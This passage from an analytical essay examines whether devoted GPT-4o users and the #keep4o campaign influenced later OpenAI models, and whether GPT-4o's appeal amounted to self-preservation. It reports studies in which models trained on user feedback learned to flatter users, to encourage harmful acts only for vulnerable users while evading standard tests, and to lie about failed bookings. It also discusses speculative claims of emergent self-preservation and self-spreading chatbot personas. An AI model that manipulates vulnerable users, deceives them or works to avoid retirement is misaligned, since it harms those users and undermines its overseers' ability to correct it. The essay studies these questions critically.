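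kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Attached users rarely change the result if they are only 2% of the users choosing between answers. In the invented example below, attached users choose the warmer of two answers 95% of the time, and other users choose it 48% of the time.

| How often attached users rate, compared with others | Their share of ratings | Votes for the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.1% | 48.0% |
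| 20 times as often | 2.0% | 48.9% |
| 45 times as often | 4.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 times as often | 9.1% | 52.3% |

If attached users give feedback at 20 times the usual rate, they can decide the outcome only if everyone else is almost evenly split. OpenAI could reduce their influence further by counting each person once.

Ordinary users affect a later model much more than attached users do. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the more agreeable answer led by 8.6 percentage points. If 98% of ChatGPT's ratings showed the same lead, and the 2% from attached users favoured agreeable answers by 90 points, ordinary users would contribute 8.4 points to the overall lead and attached users only 1.8. A model trained on those ratings would become more agreeable mainly because of people who had never heard of Keep4o. This could happen even if those people don't like flattery.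 Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement is usually fair when users are mostly right, but the model may still learn a general habit of agreeing.

OpenAI also learns little from ratings about what attached users wanted. These users can give a GPT-5 answer a thumbs-down, but they can't use a rating to ask for Hugh back. If someone votes down every answer in protest, OpenAI can't tell from those votes how they would prefer the model to respond.

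*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, but decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because the reactions were hard to interpret. Thumbs-up reactions, like the hearts in Meta's other experiment, often came at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. Meta still used two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for whether the user would keep chatting, to help select training examples.

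Attached users could have more influence in the conversations they care about most. Suppose emotional conversations supply 5% of all ratings, and attached users rate only those conversations. Their 2% of all ratings would then make up about 39% of the ratings for emotional conversations. With the same preferences as in the table, the warmer answer would win about 66% of those votes. A company can also accidentally increase a group's influence when it selects training data. Nie and colleagues found that a common way to find difficult conversations, choosing those with the lowest average scores, would have overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. Long conversations tended to score lower whether or not they were difficult, so the researchers used a different method.

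### A model that recognises receptive users

A model that can tell users apart can learn to please a small group without changing how it treats everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users, months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to write more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour,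 the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to take drugs and told them that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a more realistic version of the therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and still gave everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions did not have to mention gullibility, because the model could learn to tell the groups apart by other differences.

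An example with invented scores shows why 2% of users was enough. Suppose an encouraging reply earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and a sensible reply earns the opposite. A model that is sensible with everyone scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores −0.96. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users scores 1. That is only 0.04 more than the sensible model, but nothing offsets the gain, because the other 98% of users never see the harmful replies and so cannot vote them down.

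If 0.1% of ChatGPT's users gave about 2% of its ratings, their share of the feedback could roughly match that of the vulnerable group in this experiment. But people attached to GPT-4o are not necessarily gullible, and many campaigners would presumably vote against harmful encouragement. A model could also learn harmless behavior in the same way, such as using a warmer tone with people who like it.

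Williams and colleagues found it hard to prevent the targeting. Harmful advice was little affected even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

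The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers designed the simulated vulnerable users to reward harm, so the study did not measure how often real users do. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training, but all the models tested are far weaker than those OpenAI now trains. The experiment gives companies a good reason to check how their models treat different users, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o or its successors targeted anyone.

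Later studies have covered only parts of this process. Meta trained a chatbot on real users' heart reactions but measured the effect on users as a whole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models descriptions of users but didn't train them on those users' feedback. Neither study checked whether a model trained on real users' ratings had learned to treat a receptive minority differently.

### Memory and personal settings

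An attached user can change how ChatGPT treats them personally, whatever other users prefer, by turning up the warmth setting, writing instructions, or letting a new model use memories of earlier conversations. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI explained this approach by writing that "a single default can’t capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users. These features change the text the model receives, not its weights, so one person's settings do not affect anyone else. A company could also personalize its models by training separate weights for different kinds of users.

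Stored details about a user can affect what a model says as well as its tone. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to personal details that fitted the user. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The researchers used invented people and questions designed to elicit agreement, so the increases could be quite different in everyday use.

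Personalisation can also change the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some models personalised their replies using earlier conversations or answers to a questionnaire, and others did not. People who used the personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. If this also happens in ChatGPT, it is harder to learn what users want, because the chatbot may have influenced the preferences that OpenAI is measuring. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls an extreme version of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. The paper also warns that a model with information about someone's emotional vulnerabilities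 could become very good at manipulating that person.

### Tests of who comes back

HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, won its A/B test in April 2025 partly because of its higher return rate. In August, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But it still tracked whether they returned "daily, weekly, or monthly".

A return rate counts each person once, so heavy users don't get the extra influence they have in ratings. Suppose 0.1% of users came back every day to one version of a model and never to another, while everyone else returned equally often to both. The two return rates would differ by 0.1 percentage points. If about half of users return on a given day, OpenAI would need roughly 1.9 million people on each version for that difference to be statistically significant. OpenAI has described its A/B tests as involving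 "a small number" of users.

The effects that such tests do detect are much larger. In Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters, seven of the eight versions it released improved engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. In one failure, Nie and colleagues' model of people's preferences favoured the twelfth version by about 70% to 30%, but real users engaged with it less. A week is too short to show how attached someone will be to a chatbot after a year.

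Attached users could have more influence on OpenAI's tests if the company counted messages instead of people, or analyzed subscribers' behavior separately. There is no public evidence that they changed the result of any test. Some may not have taken part, because they had selected GPT-4o manually while OpenAI was testing new default models.

### Conversations and posts as training data

Later models such as GPT-5.1 may also have picked up some of GPT-4o's style if OpenAI trained them on GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI trains new models partly on answers from existing ones, and the goblin episode showed that this can preserve an unintended habit, but OpenAI has not said which models' answers it uses.

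Meta's work shows that conversations can influence a new model even when they serve only as prompts. To stop their model from using too many emoji, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text they gave to the scoring model, so emoji could no longer raise a response's score. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers concluded that their model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. A company that trained a new model on long, affectionate chats with GPT-4o could see a similar effect.

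The campaign's public posts probably had much less influence. Wu collected 61,846 of them. At an assumed 50 tokens each, they contain about three million tokens, while companies train large models on trillions. Even with only one trillion training tokens, the posts would make up about three in every million. Their effect could be larger on a narrow subject such as GPT-4o itself, since few other people wrote about it in such detail. About 30% of the posts that Wu could classify were about users' experiences with the model or how OpenAI had behaved. A later model could learn from the posts what people had loved about GPT-4o, but it would not necessarily respond as GPT-4o did.

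### Who is missing from the signal?

Ratings and usage figures cover only people who still use ChatGPT. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like a new model and 400 dislike it. If half of the 400 leave, satisfaction rises from 60% to 75% (600 of 800), although the model has not changed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that OpenAI was still struggling to keep subscribers in April 2026. It did not report how many had left because of GPT-4o, so the loss could have little to do with the campaign.

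After August 2025, free users could rate answers but could not choose GPT-4o, and they had no subscription to cancel. OpenAI could learn whether they liked its current models, but not whether they would have preferred GPT-4o.

The people GPT-4o harmed may be the hardest to find in this data. Someone with a delusion might give a thumbs-up to the reply that makes it worse. People who are hospitalized or die stop rating answers, and their families may never have used ChatGPT.

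Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Altman later said that serious problems affected "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be underestimating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

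### Pressure on managers

People who don't show up in the measurements can still complain, contact executives or sue. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of enthusiastic emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails alerted OpenAI to a danger, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour.

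Vocal users also persuaded OpenAI to withdraw HH in April and to restore GPT-4o in August, each time within days. A group that supplies 2% of ratings can write most of the comments in an online discussion, and managers cannot immediately tell how many other users agree.

Attached users probably had more influence through protest than through their ratings. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, but that decision concerned access to an existing model. The evidence that they changed a later model is mainly Altman's promise in October 2025 of a personality more like GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's later statement that subscribers' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

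Staff also have to turn a manager's request for a warmer model into training, and the result may differ from what the protesters wanted. One way is to have an AI judge score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position.

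The researchers then trained small Llama models with these criteria, and others with criteria favouring the opposite of each value. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and the second 36.9%. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about six percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, the experiment shows how a company could ask only for a more supportive model and get one that agrees too much.

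### Can anyone isolate the campaign's effect?

OpenAI might have made ChatGPT warmer after August 2025 even without a campaign, to please people who simply found GPT-5 too formal or to keep up with competitors. Turley's "Code Orange" came before GPT-5.1. Altman's memo about user signals followed in December, too late to explain GPT-5.1's warmth, but it could have affected later models. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT had missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so the company had good reason to want a more appealing chatbot.

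A warmer model is weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because each of these explanations predicts one. Some records that OpenAI presumably has would be much more informative.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The weight of user ratings in training before and after August 2025 | Whether OpenAI began to rely more on users' general taste |
| The source of those ratings | How much feedback came from people who chose GPT-4o |
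| A/B results for GPT-4o's users and for everyone else | Whether both groups wanted the same changes |
| Dated plans for GPT-5.1's personality | Which changes OpenAI had decided on before the protest |

If the weight on user ratings rose from 10% to 20% after August, that would suggest users as a whole had gained influence. It would not show that the campaign caused the change, because managers might have ordered the increase to catch up with a competitor. The campaign would be a more likely explanation if the weight stayed the same while staff added examples of warm replies, especially if the staff's notes mentioned GPT-4o.

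OpenAI could measure the effect of the ratings more directly by training two versions of the same model, one with feedback from GPT-4o's users and one without. Any consistent difference in their manner would come from that feedback. The experiment would not measure the campaign's influence on managers, because a manager who had read the protests could have asked for a warmer tone in both versions.

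## Did GPT-4o last longer because it won defenders?

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT about six months longer than OpenAI had planned because users objected when the company removed it. Some people concerned with AI safety see this as a warning that users can become devoted to a chatbot trained to please them and resist when the company tries to withdraw it. If the company gives in, the model's pleasing behaviour survives too, including any part that does harm.

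This can happen even if nobody intends it. The model doesn't have to want to survive, the company may only want satisfied customers, and the campaigners may have good reasons. The models that please people most would still be the hardest to withdraw, whether or not they were safe. That matters most when a company discovers a serious fault after release and needs to act quickly. The fault could even be what people love about the model, since someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may defend it more fiercely than someone it helped with a spreadsheet.

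Sam Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

### Who made the argument first?

The general idea is older than ChatGPT. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, prompted one reader to recall warning about ten years earlier that an AI trained to win human approval might produce "some kind of a hyper-efficient memetic virus", meaning an idea that spreads because it is good at getting people to pass it on. Another reader dated to November 2022 a similar thought that people who post AI-written text online may favour chatbot characters that lead people to copy them. These early versions concerned the spread of text and characters, not a company's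 decision to keep a model.

Lopez seems to have been the first to apply the idea to GPT-4o in any detail, although someone may have made the point earlier on X. She wrote that the model had "inspired a successful campaign to get it back online". At first she had thought GPT-4o found this tactic by luck, but she was no longer sure. She added that even if it was a "happy accident", "future models will know it works".

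The best-known statement came from roon, the OpenAI employee who had complained in August about messages that GPT-4o seemed to have written. On 6 November 2025 he posted on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Wu notes that roon later deleted the post and that a public list of signatories from July 2026 confirms he was a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

The post does not mention the campaign. VentureBeat reported that roon apologised for the phrasing but stood by his reasoning. He thought training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. He also saw the campaign as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement.

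VentureBeat also gave the fullest version of the argument. It described a "loyalty loop", in which people used GPT-4o more because it soothed them, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to defend it. It called the result "emergent self-preservation", but "not in the literal sense of agency". The article attributed this view to "some researchers" and named only roon.

### How strong is Lopez's evidence?

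Lopez studied something much narrower than attachment to GPT-4o. She searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases in which a user had begun promoting a chatbot character. She called the characters Spiral Personas because they kept writing about spirals and recursion. Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Others kept "spores", files that describe a character so its user can recreate it elsewhere. Users also set up forums, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. Lopez called a character parasitic only if it both spread this way and harmed the user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs.

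The timing suggests GPT-4o played a part. Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after the 27 March update. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, and the activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed it. However, OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's memory on 10 April, and users were copying seeds from one another. GPT-4o was also the default model, which would have raised its share of the cases.

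Lopez had no comparison group, and she searched where such posts collect. She guessed that the true number of cases was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Ten thousand cases would be one for every 70,000 people who used ChatGPT each week that August. She found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a seed. Reddit posts alone cannot show whether the chatbot or the user first suggested spreading the character.

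Readers also disputed her interpretation. One said she had no support for calling most cases "clearly parasitic", and the essay now says they seem parasitic to her. Another suggested that users might believe they were helping fellow sentient beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. This reader argued that nobody could predict which characters would spread without knowing why people chose to spread them. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, also asked what the comparison with parasites predicts.

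The evidence is weaker still as an explanation of Keep4o, because Lopez was writing about characters, which can move between models. One reader, who described a months-long altered mental state brought on by a chatbot, said they had recreated the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. When Lopez tried a few user-shared seeds on GPT-5, they produced a similar sort of character about half the time. Such characters do not depend on GPT-4o, whereas many campaigners believed that theirs could exist nowhere else. Lopez gave the campaign only a few lines, and nobody has published a count of how many #keep4o posters resembled her cases.

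### Does GPT-4o's history fit the pattern of selection?

Natural selection requires that individuals differ in some trait, that the trait affect which of them survive or reproduce, and that their offspring inherit it. For chatbots, this means models must differ in whatever trait wins them defenders, companies must keep some models because of that trait, and later models must inherit it.

A formula from animal breeding shows why keeping a popular model is not enough:

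R = h²S

S is the average of the individuals a breeder keeps minus the average of the whole group. Offspring inherit a proportion h² of this difference, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose a company's models average 5 out of 10 for how much they please people, and the ones it keeps average 7, so S is 2. New models will average 6 if they inherit half of the difference, but 5 if they inherit none of it, however hard people fight to keep their favourites.

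Models differ in manner, and OpenAI described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. It is less clear which difference won GPT-4o its defenders. Keeman and Keeman expected GPT-4o to score higher for empathy but found almost no difference between the three models they tested, though they used an older version of GPT-4o than the one people lost.

Many people may have defended GPT-4o simply because it was ChatGPT's default model for so long, and being the default is not a trait that a later model can inherit.

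The best evidence that defenders kept a model available is that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers in August 2025 after removing it. The 190 days between its first removal and its retirement were nearly 30% of its total time in ChatGPT, and subscribers had it for most of them. But OpenAI said it restored the model both because users liked its conversational style and because subscribers needed time to move their work. The second reason would have applied to a much less likeable model too.

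OpenAI also restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 that month, although none had a comparable following. The protest over GPT-4o may have led OpenAI to restore them too. But GPT-4.1 and o4-mini lasted exactly as long as GPT-4o, and OpenAI scheduled o3's retirement for late August 2026, six months after GPT-4o's. If users' devotion protected a model, GPT-4o should have outlasted all three. OpenAI retired it on schedule in February 2026, when it had more vocal defenders than ever.

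Public protest does not always favour the more pleasing model, either. In April 2025, complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw HH.

Later models kept only some of GPT-4o's manner, and what they kept was largely the choice of OpenAI's staff. Within a week of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI was working to give the model some of GPT-4o's warmth. Altman wrote that the result should be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (2025).

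A company may not be able to copy a model's character even if it wants to. An OpenAI developer said GPT-4o's character was not reproducible because random factors change a model's personality in every training run, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events" involving real mourning*. Training a new model on old answers or conversations could pass on some habits, but not the whole character.

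Deliberate design does not remove the danger. In *AI Craziness* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model with GPT-4o's strengths and without its faults would be possible but extremely difficult to build, because the qualities people wanted in GPT-4o were the unsafe ones. If he is right, a company could reproduce the problem by giving GPT-4o's defenders what they asked for. So far, though, appealing to them has not made a successor hard to remove. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1, but it withdrew that model after four months.

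A later model could also learn about the Keep4o campaign from its training data. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models will learn from the campaign that loyal users can reverse a shutdown. It predicts that models trained on text from 2025 and 2026 will show more self-preservation and hide it better. But that text also covers GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, which loyal users failed to prevent. A model can also describe a tactic without using it, and stronger self-preservation in a new model could have many causes besides Keep4o.

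### Don't people defend all sorts of products?

People also protest changes to products that aren't chatbots. Platformer compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the furor that used to follow changes to Facebook. Its writer had once asked why Google Docs gained only about one new feature a year, and the team answered that "users hate change".

People have also mourned chatbots that never had GPT-4o's particular training. On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. One attendee said in a eulogy that perhaps their whole identity was "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

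These comparisons make Keep4o look less strange, but they do not fully answer the safety argument. A chatbot can write its users' complaints for them and tell them that it loves them, which Facebook never did, and it can adapt its words to each person.

Campaigners also had their own reasons, including trust, creative work and promises they felt OpenAI had broken. Some of these reasons came from the model itself, just as a good novel gives readers a reason to want it kept in print. This sort of influence is harmless, but it becomes worrying when it weakens people's judgement about what they want, as unnoticed flattery can.

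GPT-4o's manner was the same on 6 August and 8 August, but OpenAI had removed the model in between. Lai divided users' posts into three groups by how strongly they described the change as forced. Claims about rights rose with the strength of that language, which fits the view that losing a choice mattered. Language of grief and attachment showed no such rise, and The Decoder gives its share in the three groups as 13.6%, 17.1% and 12.9%. Few posts used the most coercive words, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the way OpenAI removed GPT-4o helped turn unhappy users into campaigners.

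Roon's reading of the campaign could also be used to dismiss almost any demand from users. If protesting shows that a model has manipulated people, then objecting to its removal strengthens the case for removing it, while staying silent lets the company conclude that nobody minds. The #keep4o movement objected to the description of users' trust as a "psychiatric crisis". Kore, a GPT-4o user whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it dehumanising to call such people "zombies" whom the model had "mind controlled".

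Mowshowitz replied that only a very small percentage of GPT-4o's users fitted that description. He thought most of the model's defenders did not, though some clearly did, such as those who repeatedly posted its output word for word. Roon was also less dismissive than his most famous post suggests. After many very depressed people told him that talking to a chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, kept them from "an even darker place", he wrote that this was probably a good thing, unless it replaced something better in the long term. He added that it was basically impossible to tell from afar.

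Critics can avoid the circular argument by relying on evidence other than users' loyalty. For example, Roon's claim that GPT-4o reinforced delusions can be checked against conversations. The campaign has no bearing on whether that claim is true, and if it is, it would count against the model even if nobody campaigned.

Others blame the company. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who argued that people want self-destructive things and that companies such as OpenAI have a strong incentive to supply them. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model* points out that people chose the training signals and retention targets that favoured GPT-4o's behaviour. Retiring one model does not change those incentives, so the next popular model could have the same faults.

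### Attachment, cause and intention

Discussions of GPT-4o often conflate three claims: that people loved the model, that it made them campaign to keep it, and that it was trying to survive. Evidence for one does not establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users were attached to GPT-4o | What people say about the model, and how they react to losing it | Strong, for a minority of users |
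| GPT-4o caused the campaign | Similar people using different models, and chats showing who first suggested protesting | Its manner probably contributed; little evidence that it persuaded people to protest |
| GPT-4o sought to survive | Repeated, unprompted efforts to win defenders, adapted to the situation | No good evidence |

GPT-4o's appeal almost certainly helped cause the campaign, since fewer people would have protested over a model they found dull. The main evidence that it also persuaded people to protest is messages and posts it apparently wrote, but people who had already decided to complain could have asked it to draft them. Most people who protested on 7 and 8 August had also just lost access to the model in ChatGPT, so it could hardly have coached them during those two days. Before the February retirement, however, users had fifteen days to discuss it with the model.

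OpenAI could check its chat records for whether the user or the model raised the idea first. Outside researchers could run a simpler test by giving several models the same scripted conversation, in which an affectionate user mentions that the model is about to be retired, and counting how often each model urges the user to protest without being asked. They could include the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots until the API shutdown in January, but not the March 2025 version that people defended.

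Showing that GPT-4o sought to survive would take much more evidence. We would need to see it try to win defenders in many different situations, without users inviting it to, and switch approaches when one failed. A chat in which it begs not to be deleted is weak evidence, because language models are trained on many stories about frightened AIs and readily continue them. GPT-4o's training data ended in June 2024, so it could only have learned of its retirement from a user or a web search.

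Lopez thought the behaviour she described had most likely emerged without malice. In a reply to a reader, she accepted that words such as "trying" might not apply to the characters, though she was increasingly convinced that they did. Another reader objected that OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT by keeping only the versions that persuaded users to spread them, so it would be strange if the model had acquired that aim.

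One of Keeman and Keeman's scripts offers a small piece of evidence against the idea that GPT-4o took every chance to deepen a bond with users. In the script, a manipulative user tried to make each model feel guilty and get unsafe medical advice from it. GPT-4o sometimes gave unsafe advice, but its first six replies got full marks for keeping appropriate boundaries as an AI, while the other two models' scores fell to 8 out of 10. A model intent on deepening the bond would probably have scored lower. However, the researchers had told all three models to be honest about their limitations, and a ten-message script cannot show how GPT-4o behaved after months of conversation with someone who loved it.
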